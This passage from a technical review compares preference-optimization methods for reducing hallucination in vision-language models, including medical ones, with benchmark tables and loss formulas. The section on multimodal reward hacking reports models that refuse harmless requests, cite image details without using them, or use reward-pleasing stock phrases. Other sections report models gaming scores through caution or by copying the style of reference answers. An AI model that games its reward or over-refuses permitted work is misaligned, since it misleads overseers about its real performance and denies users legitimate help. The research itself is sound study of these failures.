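Kim and colleagues next built training pairs around the four types of error. A program searched each question and answer for keywords, such as the names of scans and organs or the words "left" and "upper". GPT-4o then swapped the keyword for a plausible wrong one, as in the left/right pair of X-ray reports. For each image, the team also retrieved a similar one that differed in the same detail, such as disease on the left side instead of the right.

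They trained LLaVA-Med on 10,000 of these examples with three different losses. Ordinary DPO contrasted the correct answer with the altered one. CoPO kept the correct answer and contrasted the original image with the retrieved one. mDPO used both contrasts. They used the same keyword lists to sort the test questions into the groups in the table.

| Training | All questions | Modality | Side or position | Anatomy | Specificity |
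|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8,231 | 557 | 522 | 6,233 | 813 |
| None | 38.7% | 49.8% | 26.6% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| SFT on ordinary examples | 41.0% | 56.2% | 30.2% | 43.2% | 14.2% |
| Best of the nine variants in each column | 42.0% | 63.6% | 32.9% | 43.4% | 14.9% |
| Targeted pairs, DPO | 45.5% | 69.4% | 35.9% | 45.5% | 20.8% |
| Targeted pairs, CoPO | 45.6% | 69.0% | 36.0% | 45.6% | 20.8% |
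| Targeted pairs, mDPO | 45.4% | 69.1% | 35.9% | 45.5% | 20.9% |

Targeted pairs gave the best result in every column. They improved the model's answers about side and position, but it still got nearly two-thirds of those questions wrong. The anatomy column adds little separate information, because its keywords match three-quarters of all the questions.

The three losses gave almost identical results, although they train the model on different contrasts. CoPO uses no wrong answers, so it never directly compares "left" and "right" as answers for the same image, but it still matched DPO on side and position. This suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than the choice among these losses.

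We can't tell from the results why the examples helped. The correct answers were all rich in details about scans, sides and organs, and training the model to imitate them might have worked just as well. Kim and colleagues ran SFT only on the ordinary examples, so the 4.6-point lead over SFT combines the effect of better examples with any effect of the preferences. LLaVA-Med's limited vision could also have held performance to the same level under all three losses. And since all three losses compare whole answers, we can't infer from their similar results whether a loss applied only to the wrong word would do better.

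Kim and colleagues tested the targeted models only on questions, so they did not measure whether the longer reports became less vague or had fewer side errors.

### Why left and right are especially hard

A standard chest X-ray shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the patient's right side is on the left of the image. *Your other Left!* (2025) tested whether models can handle this reversal. GPT-4o and Pixtral, an open model, did no better than chance on questions about relative position unless the researchers had flipped or rotated the image so that the patient's right side was on the right. The researchers concluded that the models rely on where organs usually are instead of where they appear in the image.

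*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) found a related weakness in LLaVA-Med and another medical model. It altered one detail in medical reasoning text and measured how often the model's answer followed the change. When the models had to continue from the altered text, their answers followed 86.0% and 74.3% of changes to whether a finding was present, but 17.2% and 47.4% of changes to which side it was on. Both models followed changes of side least, although some of the groups had fewer than 25 test cases.

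A preference pair that swaps "left" for "right" gives the model the correct label for one image. To label a new image correctly, the model must also find the structure and apply the correct convention for left and right.

### Which words earn the reward

DPO's margin is a sum over all the words in an answer, so we can't tell from the total which words produced it. To find out, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, compared three models they had trained with the same reference model: one with DPO, one with MMedPO, and one with their own method, FiRe-MPO, which rewards only the phrases that differ between two nearly identical answers.

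They couldn't simply compare the words within one report. In one mathematical reading of DPO, the log-ratio for a single token mixes two things:

$$\beta a_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here a_t is the log-ratio for token t, r_t is the reward for that token, and V_t is the total reward expected from that token onwards. The V terms change between positions, so a higher ratio for "left" than for "shows" doesn't mean "left" had a higher reward. Comparing different models on the same token after the same text avoids this problem.

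All three models therefore scored the same chest X-ray reports from the IU-Xray collection, each in a correct version and a version with medical errors. A language program marked the medical words, such as findings, body parts and measurements. For each report, the researchers added up each model's log-ratios over those words. They recorded which model had the highest total on the correct reports and the lowest on the incorrect ones, because a good model should make wrong medical words less likely. They repeated the count for the remaining words as a control.

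| Share of reports won on | DPO | MMedPO | FiRe-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical words, correct reports | 14.0% | 27.0% | 59.0% |
| Medical words, incorrect reports | 16.5% | 25.1% | 58.4% |
| Other words, correct reports | 36.2% | 33.4% | 30.4% |
| Other words, incorrect reports | 34.8% | 33.6% | 31.6% |

With three models, each would win a third of the time by chance. FiRe-MPO won much more often than that on medical words and slightly less often on other words, so it had not simply moved further from the reference model on every word.

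The 14% for DPO is a win rate, not the share of its reward that went to medical words. If the three models' totals on a report were 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, the model with 0.72 would get the full win. The comparison also favours FiRe-MPO, because its loss targets medical phrases directly and the incorrect reports came from its own training pairs. The result is good evidence that the span-based loss puts reward where its designers intended, but it doesn't measure whether the model then reads images more accurately.

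### Reference answers teach a style

Expert comparisons are expensive, so medical DPO often uses an existing reference answer as the preferred one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. The references tend to be short and structured, while the model's answers are longer and more explanatory. The model can then lower its loss by copying the style of the references.

When Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues trained a model with DPO on such pairs, its answers became about as short as the references and it ranked the preferred answer above the rejected one more and more often, but its medical accuracy didn't improve. Huang, Zhu and colleagues also name overfitting to superficial cues as a weakness of medical preference methods in *Beyond Surface Features* (2026).

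To test the effect of style, they kept the loss the same and rewrote the pairs. In one version, both answers in each pair used the short reference style. In another, both used the style of the model's own answers, with only the medically wrong phrase changed. The table gives accuracy on two sets of radiology questions.

| Style of the two answers | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against the model's own answer | 56.6% | 57.4% |
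| Both in the reference style | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| Both in the model's style | 63.6% | 58.1% |

Giving both answers the same style helped on both SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The model's own style worked better on SLAKE, but the reference style worked clearly better on VQA-RAD, where answers are very short. Matching the styles seems to be the important factor, since the two answers then can't be distinguished by style.

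### How FiRe-MPO works

FiRe-MPO starts from an answer the model wrote. If the answer contains a medical error, an AI editor corrects only the faulty phrase, and the corrected version becomes the preferred answer. If the answer is right, the editor inserts a plausible error to create the rejected answer. In reports, the editor may change at most two or three words per sentence.

The loss ignores everything except the edited phrases. Let D(m) be the total implicit reward of those phrases in the preferred answer minus the total in the rejected answer, given the image m. The full loss is

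$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(D(m)\big)-\gamma\log\sigma\big(-D(m')\big)+\alpha\Big(\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

The first term is DPO restricted to the edited phrases. The second reverses the preference and uses m′, a copy of the image with noise over the region that the question is about. This discourages the model from favouring the correct answer when the evidence is obscured. However, it does so by training the model to favour the wrong answer, which is an odd target, though γ is only 0.1.

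The last part limits how far the model moves from the reference model, token by token. The forward KL term, weighted by λ, penalises the model for giving low probability to words that are likely under the reference model. The reverse term penalises it for giving high probability to words that are unlikely under the reference model. The researchers set α to 0.01 and λ to 0.5.

### Results against five other methods

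Two of the five competing methods also restrict the reward to part of the answer. Sarkar and Etemad (2025) developed RRPO for video in *Self-alignment of Large Video Language Models with Refined Regularized Preference Optimization*. It rewards the phrases that differ between the two answers and adds only the forward KL term. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed the other method, *Mask-DPO*, for text-only models. Its original loss skips wrong sentences in the preferred answer and correct sentences in the rejected one, and has no KL term.

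The researchers graded the reports with the GREEN score, from Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*. A language model compares a report with its reference, counts the findings that match, and counts clinically significant errors of six types, including a finding in the wrong place:

$$\mathrm{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{significant errors}}$$

GREEN gives a report with four matched findings and one opacity on the wrong side a score of 0.80, but a report with nine matched findings and the same mistake scores 0.90. GREEN's ranking of reports agreed with six radiologists' error counts about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. However, its count of significant errors differed from their average by 1.5 per report, so it does not reliably detect single errors.

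The next table shows the average over SLAKE, VQA-RAD and IU-Xray reports. It lists the GREEN score for the reports separately, and both scores are out of 100. Qwen3-VL is a general model with 4 billion parameters.

| Method | HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B: average | Reports | Qwen3-VL 4B: average | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 71.6 | 63.2 | 72.2 |
| DPO | 64.5 | 71.7 | 62.7 | 71.1 |
| mDPO | 64.8 | 73.2 | 63.9 | 71.7 |
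| MMedPO | 66.4 | 74.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |
| RRPO | 68.2 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 73.3 |
| Mask-DPO | 61.5 | 58.4 | 66.1 | 75.1 |
| FiRe-MPO | 69.7 | 80.7 | 67.4 | 76.2 |

FiRe-MPO had the best average on both models, about five points above DPO. DPO barely changed the report scores, while RRPO raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's by 7 points and FiRe-MPO raised them by 9. Mismatched styles didn't put the DPO baseline at a disadvantage, because DPO trained on pairs in the model's own style got identical scores on the questions.

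The comparison has no SFT control, even though the training and test questions come from the same three collections. Given Kim and colleagues' results, this is a serious gap. It weakens the evidence for improvement over the starting model more than the evidence for the ranking of the methods. The tests also don't score side errors separately.

One published example shows why such a score would need careful interpretation. Asked about an abdominal scan, HuatuoGPT-Vision placed something on the patient's right, while the reference answer used the left and right of the image. After FiRe-MPO training, the model used the image's left and right and matched the reference. It may have learned the dataset's convention without interpreting the scan more accurately.

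### The collapse without a KL term

Removing both KL terms lowered HuatuoGPT-Vision's report score from 80.7 to 58.4, below the 71.6 it had before any training. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues argue that a reward on a few words is too sparse to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable.

The version without KL has the same scores as Mask-DPO on all three tests, so it is the same result and not a second confirmation of Mask-DPO's failure. The version with only forward KL likewise matches RRPO's scores. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the loss of the forward term, but either term alone was enough to prevent the collapse, and the reverse term alone gave a report score of 81.0, slightly higher than both terms together.

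The mechanism is also uncertain. The paper says the KL terms keep the unedited words unchanged, but its pseudocode computes those terms only over the edited phrases.

Training without the KL term doesn't always cause a collapse. On Qwen3-VL, the same masked loss raised the report score from 72.2 to 75.1. In Sarkar and Etemad's tests on a video model, training without the KL term still improved the average score by 0.6 points, compared with 2.5 points with it. The original Mask-DPO raised a text model's share of factually correct sentences from 49% to 78%, while the same training without the mask raised it to 68%. Mask-DPO scores whole sentences, so its reward covers far more text than a few edited words.

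The noisy-image term contributed much less than the KL terms. Adding it raised the three-test average from 69.3 to 69.7 but lowered the report score from 81.8 to 80.7. Most of FiRe-MPO's advantage therefore came from the text side.

To separate the effect of the pairs from that of the loss, the researchers trained every combination and tested it on SLAKE. With the DPO loss, replacing reference-style pairs with FiRe-MPO's pairs raised accuracy from 62.0% to 64.3%. Then switching to FiRe-MPO's loss raised it to 68.1%. The loss made a clear difference here, unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where all three losses scored whole answers. But FiRe-MPO's loss differs from DPO's in its span-level reward, its KL terms and its use of the image, so the 3.8-point gain can't be credited to the span-level reward alone.

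## Do lower hallucination scores mean better seeing or more cautious answers?

Lower hallucination scores usually reflect both better seeing and more cautious answers, and the scores alone can't show how much each contributes. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, shortened LLaVA-1.5 7B's captions and found that this alone reproduced more than half of the drop in invented objects achieved by three preference-trained versions on everyday photographs. Reinforcement learning can make a model even more cautious if a single score covers the whole answer. Scoring each clause separately has worked better, at least for objects.

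### How leaving things out lowers the rate

Suppose annotators list ten objects in a photograph of a kitchen: a woman, a stove, a pot, a kettle, a bowl, a knife, a sink, a window, a clock and a towel. A model writes, "A woman stands at a stove with a pot and a kettle. Beside her are a bowl, a knife, a spoon and a cup, and behind her are a sink and a window." The spoon and the cup aren't in the photograph. A more cautious model writes only the first sentence.

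| Caption | Real objects | False objects | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 8 | 2 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| First sentence only | 4 | 0 | 0% | 40% | 57% |
| Both sentences, without the spoon and cup | 8 | 0 | 0% | 80% | 89% |

The last two captions both have a perfect hallucination rate, but only the last one requires the model to tell real objects from invented ones. The caption score separates them. It comes from Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, who define it as the harmonic mean of accuracy and coverage:

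$$\text{caption score}=\frac{2(1-H)\,C}{(1-H)+C}$$

Here H is the hallucination rate and C is coverage. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low, so a model can't get a good score by naming almost nothing. AMBER's own combined score lacks this protection because it averages 1 − CHAIR with the F1 score on yes/no questions and leaves out coverage.

### Cutting captions short

A model finishes an answer by writing an end token. Lee added a constant to that token's logit at every step, which made LLaVA-1.5 7B stop sooner. Because the model always chose its most likely next token, the result was the original caption cut short, so no improvement could come from better vision. Lee adjusted the constant until the shortened captions had the same coverage as a preference-trained model's captions, then compared the hallucination rates of the two sets.

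Lee tested RLAIF-V, CSR, HA-DPO and CHAIR-DPO, four trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B, on 500 MSCOCO photographs. CHAIR-DPO, from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), uses a reward based on CHAIR.

| Model | False object mentions | Coverage | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption | Share of the reduction reproduced by stopping early |
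|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 | 61% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 | 77% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 | 86% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 | Too uncertain |

RLAIF-V cut the hallucination rate by 11.0 points. Shortening the original model's captions to the same coverage cut it by 6.7 points, to about 7.6%, which is about 61% of RLAIF-V's reduction. On another 500 photographs, this share was 58% for RLAIF-V, 61% for CHAIR-DPO and 74% for CSR. The shares varied more on AMBER, from 20% for RLAIF-V, which lost little coverage there, to about 100% for CSR.

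Stopping a caption early lowers its hallucination score because invented objects tend to come late. The trained models also left out mainly the later objects, dropping 3 to 7% of the real objects in the first third of the original model's list but 36 to 51% of those in the last third.

However, the trained models didn't do this by writing much less. RLAIF-V's captions were slightly longer than the original model's but still named one fewer kind of object. When Lee shortened the original captions to match the trained models' length instead of their coverage, the shortened captions reproduced at most 22% of the reduction for these three models. A comparison at equal length would therefore have missed most of the effect.

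Lee also tried the reverse, making the trained models write longer captions. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR regained only 2 to 9% of their lost coverage, and at least 94% of the extra object mentions repeated objects already in the caption. Yet the original model had named about half of the real objects that these models missed. Some of those were probably lucky guesses. When Lee added the original model's most confident extra objects to the trained models' captions, more than half of the additions were wrong.

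RLAIF-V's result could be explained by its labelling rule, which counts only rejected claims. Under this rule, a description with three safe claims beats one with eleven correct claims and one mistake. Balancing the lengths of the two answers doesn't remove the incentive to make fewer claims, because a long answer can still contain few checkable ones.

There is also evidence that RLAIF-V uses the image better. Lee measured how training had changed the log-probability of each object word in the original captions. Under RLAIF-V, it fell by an average of 2.7 for real objects and 6.9 for invented ones. This gap of 4.2 shrank to 0.9 when Lee swapped in a different photograph, so most of it depended on the image. RLAIF-V had become less likely to name objects in general, but also better at distinguishing real objects from invented ones. For the other three models, the gap was below 0.6 and was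 no wider with the correct photograph than with a different one.

Scores on yes/no questions can also change because a model says "yes" more or less often. On POPE, RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original model. When Lee made the original model say "yes" as often as each trained model did, without changing anything else, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of theirs. Alqahtani and colleagues saw the same kind of shift after plain DPO, with precision on POPE rising from 89.9% to 90.6% and recall falling from 79.1% to 78.1%. Saying "yes" less often might also explain part of RLAIF-V's fall on HallusionBench from 46.86% to 35.43%, but this would need a separate test.

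Methods that change only how a model generates text can have the same side effect. Fazli and colleagues tested six of them on three models and found that lower hallucination generally went with lower coverage. They also tested fine-grained perception on MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions are designed to require the image. Accuracy rose by more than one point in only two of the 18 combinations of method and model, and it fell in most.

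Caution doesn't explain every improvement, though. The method in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) shortened captions from 61 to 30 words and reduced coverage from 78% to 70%. With both versions limited to 64 tokens, the share of captions with an invented object still fell from 28.0% to 21.5%.

Lee's measurements cover only objects, for one model and one prompt. A model can also be cautious about details, for example by writing "beside the chair" instead of "to the left of the chair". Neither object coverage nor the caption score would reflect this loss of detail.

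### SCAPO and its competitors

Long and colleagues tried to lower hallucination without losing coverage. They retrained Qwen2.5-VL 7B with four preference methods: DPO, mDPO, OPA-DPO and SymMPO, a symmetric variant for images and text. The preference data came from the model's own answers, which the larger Qwen3.6-27B annotated.

Long and colleagues also tested three reinforcement-learning methods. In GRPO, the model writes several new answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same credit. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO that handle answer length differently, among other changes. Their own method, SCAPO, gives each sub-sentence its own credit.

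The table also includes three methods that need no retraining (VCD, OPERA and VTI). PhD is another test of hallucination in question answering. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | AMBER caption score | AMBER yes/no accuracy | MSCOCO caption score, original labels | MSCOCO caption score, dense labels | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.5 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 64.2 | 66.6 |
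| VCD | 76.5 | 83.8 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| OPERA | 76.3 | 84.5 | 73.7 | 65.3 | 68.5 |
| VTI | 47.7 | 85.9 | 50.2 | 33.6 | 65.4 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8 | 74.8 | 70.0 | 61.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 85.4 | 74.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 85.4 | 72.2 | 53.9 | 67.3 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8 | 66.5 | 51.4 | 66.6 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 64.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 84.1 | 65.1 | 47.4 | 64.5 |
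| SCAPO | 82.8 | 87.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 72.6 |

Plain DPO improved all three caption scores, so it doesn't always make a model say less. But the model's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell by 12 points. It may have started to favor one of the two answers, a shift like the one Lee found on POPE, but accuracy alone can't show this. VTI had the opposite result, with worse captions and better yes/no answers, so testing only one of these tasks would have been misleading for either method.

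The three GRPO-style methods all lowered the caption scores, even though they learned from the same dense object labels as SCAPO. Their descriptions also became less detailed. On a detailed-description task, an AI judge counted 41.6 separate facts per answer from the original model, 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO. SCAPO kept the count close to the original model's.

### Dense labels and local credit

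SCAPO's rewards come from a dataset called DOPA, which covers 5,000 MSCOCO training photographs. Its list of 160 objects is based on what Qwen2.5-VL tends to mention and includes 894 synonyms and word forms. For every photograph, DOPA records whether each object is present or absent. Ordinary annotations often list only what is present, so an unlisted object may be absent or overlooked.

Qwen3.6-27B labelled the images, and people checked 30 random labels for each object. If they found an error, Long and colleagues refined the instructions, relabelled the images and checked a new sample, repeating this until a sample had no errors. A sample of 30 labels with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

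The program splits each answer into sub-sentences and looks up the objects in each one. With the settings used in training, the reward formula reduces to four cases:

$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{at least one listed object is absent from the image}\\ +1 & \text{all are present, and at least one is new to the answer}\\ 0 & \text{all are present, but the answer has already named them}\\ -0.1 & \text{the sub-sentence names no listed object}\end{cases}$$

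SCAPO gives every token in a sub-sentence the same reward. In the kitchen caption, assuming all the objects are on the list, the sub-sentence about the woman at the stove gets +1, the one with the spoon and cup gets −1, and the one about the sink and window gets +1. A response-level method would apply one score to all three. SCAPO still penalises the real bowl and knife because they share a sub-sentence with the invented spoon. It would also give +1 to the sub-sentence about the sink and window if they were actually in front of the woman, because it checks only whether objects exist.

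To isolate the effect of the dense labels, Long and colleagues trained SCAPO once with ordinary MSCOCO labels and once with DOPA.

| Training | AMBER: false mentions | AMBER: coverage | MSCOCO coverage, original labels | MSCOCO coverage, dense labels | MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 64.0% | 64.3% | 50.5% | 39.6% |
| SCAPO, MSCOCO labels | 4.6% | 66.1% | 78.8% | 52.0% | 34.4% |
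| SCAPO, DOPA labels | 4.8% | 73.2% | 73.7% | 69.6% | 33.3% |

Each version learned mainly to name the objects its reward could check. With MSCOCO labels, coverage rose by 14.5 points on MSCOCO's list but by only about two on the other lists. The denser labels also transferred better to AMBER, where they raised coverage by 9.2 points. SCAPO barely changed the rate of false mentions on AMBER, so almost all of its gain in caption score came from naming more real objects.

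With MSCOCO labels, SCAPO's AMBER figures correspond to a caption score of about 78.1. Switching to dense labels, while keeping local credit, therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 6.3 points that SCAPO gained. But dense labels weren't enough by themselves, since GRPO also used them and scored only 69.9. The 12.9-point gap between SCAPO and GRPO isn't purely an effect of local credit, because GRPO also normalises its rewards within each group of answers and SCAPO doesn't.

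Training curves for coarser and finer ways of assigning credit support using sub-sentences for this task. A response-level penalty for hallucination reduced false mentions to 4%, but coverage fell sharply. Rewarding whole answers for their caption score raised coverage but also increased false mentions to 17%. Giving credit to single object words was unstable, and both coverage and false mentions rose.

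Several things make SCAPO's lead look larger than it is. The caption score with dense labels uses the same object list and labelling procedure as the training rewards, though on different photographs. SCAPO gained 14.5 points on that measure but only 6.4 with the original MSCOCO labels. Its yes/no result also depends on having the model describe the image before answering. This step alone raised the original model's accuracy from 83.9% to 86.9%, so SCAPO training added 0.5 points. The gains were smaller on Qwen3-VL, whose AMBER caption score rose from 76.0 to 78.8.

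Word-matching programs add errors of their own. In *CLOSE* (2026), the official CHAIR script flagged 214 objects in Qwen2.5-VL 7B's captions as hallucinated, 51 of them wrongly. In 26 cases it counted the colour orange as the fruit, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by describing fewer orange things.

SCAPO has no reward for correct colours, counts, sides or relations. MMHal-Bench includes questions about these, and SCAPO reduces the number of hallucinated answers there by six out of 96. That is encouraging, but the total doesn't show which kinds of error became less common.

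### Reward hacking with images

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing the task better. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a controlled setting to study it. They gave Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters an image and a question, and the models had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

They group the failures into three overlapping kinds. In decision hacking, the model refuses harmless questions because refusing is less likely to lower its reward than answering. In evidence hacking, it mentions details from the image to earn a bonus for visual evidence but doesn't use them to answer. In reward-form hacking, it uses a stock phrase or format that scores well whatever the image shows.

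The simplest reward considered only whether the model refused. For risky requests, refusing earned 3 points and answering cost 3. For harmless ones, answering earned 1.5 and refusing cost 1.5. If a model thinks a request has probability p of being risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when

$$3p-1.5(1-p) > -3p+1.5(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The model should therefore refuse many requests that it rates as probably harmless. A second version of the reward added points for sharing words with a reference answer, and a third also gave points for mentioning items on a list of the image's contents. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results. The table gives the percentage of answers it classed as reward hacking on clearly harmless or clearly risky requests.

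| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or answer only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Plus words from a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Plus words from a list of the image's contents | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Hacking was less common in larger models and in models that received credit for the content of their answers, but neither change solved the problem. With the simplest reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32B model's answers worse than its answers before reinforcement learning. With the reference answers, the judge still rated 26.4% worse. Adding ambiguous requests raised the 2B model's hacking rate under the simplest reward to 48.1%.

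The word list for visual evidence made hacking more common at every size, presumably because a model can mention an object without using it. On a separate chart-reading task, Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model check the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of visual information. That is plausible, but the two experiments used different tasks as well as different checkers. The model that checked the charts during training also judged the evaluations, which could favour the version trained with it.

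Hacking rates also depended on the training algorithm. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted a point for most other answers. The hacking rate was 48 to 53% with GRPO and 67 to 68% with RLOO, a similar algorithm. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2% for the 2B model to 45.5% for the 8B model.

Yao and colleagues also argue that training creates new failures. In several settings, hacking was more common among answers whose reward had risen than among answers overall. This shows that the reward favoured hacking, but some of the failures may not be new, because the measure leaves out whether the model had already failed on the same question.

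### How much of this applies to DPO?

DPO also gives a model an incentive to exploit a faulty score, but Yao and colleagues' rates don't apply to it. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps generating new answers and having them scored, so it can come across a rare kind of answer that the scorer overrates and repeat it until most of its answers are of that kind. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the only scoring mistakes the model can learn from are those already in the labels. RLAIF-V and CSR fall in between, since they generate and label new pairs after each round.

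Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and related methods still get worse as the model moves far from the reference model, much as in RLHF. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that several preference methods can favour poor answers where the data are sparse, even if the model has barely moved from its starting point, because with few comparisons, chance can make a bad answer look good. Comparisons that depend on telling left from right are probably rare in general datasets, so they may be especially exposed to this problem.

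The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups DPO with reinforcement learning because both push a model toward whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce. A medical model that copies the short style of its reference answers is a mild example of this.

DPO can make a model's answers more cautious or more detailed, depending on the preference labels. RLAIF-V's labels are based on claim counts and favour caution, while GPT-4o's labels favour extra detail because it prefers informative answers.

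## Do finer losses, better pairs or image contrasts correct what coarser methods miss?

Finer losses, better pairs and image contrasts correct some of what coarser methods miss. All three reduced hallucination in experiments that changed one component at a time, and one of the clearest gains came from fine-tuning a model on corrected answers before DPO. But these experiments mostly counted invented objects or combined all kinds of error into one total. None reported separate results for colours, counts or left-right position, so it is still unclear which remedy works best for those errors.

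### Separate rewards for each kind of error

Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, trained three reward models, one each for objects, attributes and relations. ChatGPT splits each sub-sentence of an answer into small factual claims of these types, and LLaVA-1.5 checks each claim against the image. One false claim is enough to mark the sub-sentence as hallucinated for that type. The reward models learn to predict these marks, and reinforcement learning uses the predictions. At the last token of each sub-sentence, the model being trained receives

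$$r=-\big(w_o h_o+w_a h_a+w_r h_r\big)$$

where each h is the predicted hallucination of one type and each w is its weight. If "the red cup is to the left of the plate" has the wrong side, the penalty arrives at the end of that sub-sentence and comes from the relation model. The training algorithm receives only the sum, though, so the signal doesn't identify the type of error. Separate models help mainly if each one detects its own type more reliably.

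Jing and Du trained an early 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with three reward models. Its MMHal-Bench scores rose from 2.00 to 3.33 out of 6 for spatial relations and from 1.25 to 3.21 for attributes and counting. LLaVA-RLHF, which uses one score per answer, reached 2.25 and 2.42. In a closer comparison, they replaced the three reward models with a single whole-answer model that also learned from AI labels. The hallucination rate was 60% with the single model and 36% with the three, a difference of about 23 answers out of 96.

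This is good evidence for finer rewards, but the comparison changed both the separation by type and the location of the reward. The total rate rose to 44% without the relation model and to 45% without the attribute model. Jing and Du don't report whether the extra errors were of the type whose reward model was removed.

In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for vision-language models that labels every token. They trained it on incorrect texts, made by changing details, that are meant to be hard to distinguish from correct ones. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* introduces a more recent scorer, Perceval, which extracts the claims about the image from a response, compares each with the image and returns those with perceptual errors. Its developers use it in reinforcement learning. Both scorers can locate a wrong word, but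 this helps only if the training loss uses that location.

### Response, segment, token and image terms

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) added three terms to ordinary DPO in *CHiP* and tested the effect of removing each. The segment term, which is close to RLHF-V's dense DPO, gives extra weight to the text that differs between the two answers. The token term compares the trained and reference models' predictions at every position. The image term treats the correct answer as preferred when it is paired with the original image and as rejected when it is paired with a noisy one.

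They trained LLaVA-1.6 7B on about 5,000 pairs from the RLHF-V dataset.

| Terms in the loss | Object HalBench, descriptions with an invented object | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Response only (DPO) | 11.0% | 43.8% |
| Response, image | 9.8% | 41.7% |
| Response, segment, token | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| Response, token, image | 8.6% | 40.6% |
| Response, segment, image | 6.1% | 40.8% |
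| All four | 4.9% | 39.6% |

The terms helped much more together than separately. Adding only the image term, or only the segment and token terms, lowered the Object HalBench rate by one or two points, which is four to six descriptions out of 300 and could easily be due to chance. Adding all three lowered it by six points. With the image term in place, the segment term made a larger difference than the token term. On MMHal-Bench's broader questions, the full method improved on DPO by only about four answers.

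The token term is less precise than its name suggests, because it measures how far the model has moved from the reference model at each position but doesn't identify which tokens are wrong. In the formula as Fu and colleagues print it, the term's gradient comes only from the rejected answer, and minimising the loss pushes the model further from the reference model on that answer.

On AMBER, CHiP lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 38.9% under DPO to 24.5%, but it also lowered coverage, the share of objects in the image that the description mentions, from 61.0% to 57.8%. Plain DPO had left coverage unchanged.

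Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, penalise individual tokens in the rejected answer. They tested the method only on text models, mainly Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, so it offers no direct evidence about images. The risk of token t depends on its log-ratio a_t between the trained and reference models:

$$r_t=\max(a_t,0),\qquad \tau=\mathrm{median}(r)+\kappa\cdot\mathrm{median}\,\big|r-\mathrm{median}(r)\big|$$

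Tokens with a risk of at least τ count as high-risk, and the method adds their average risk to the DPO loss, with a weight that grows during training. For example, if κ is 3 and five tokens have risks of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0, then τ is 0.4 and the method penalizes only the last token. Ji and Wan also allow a smoother function in place of the maximum.

A high risk means that training has made a token in the rejected answer more likely, not that the token is wrong. If a model gave the mistaken word "right" a 99% probability before training and still does, the log-ratio is near zero and the mistake carries no risk. The threshold can also fail, because DPO usually makes most of the rejected answer less likely. Once more than half of the risks are zero, the median and the threshold are zero too, so every token counts as high-risk.

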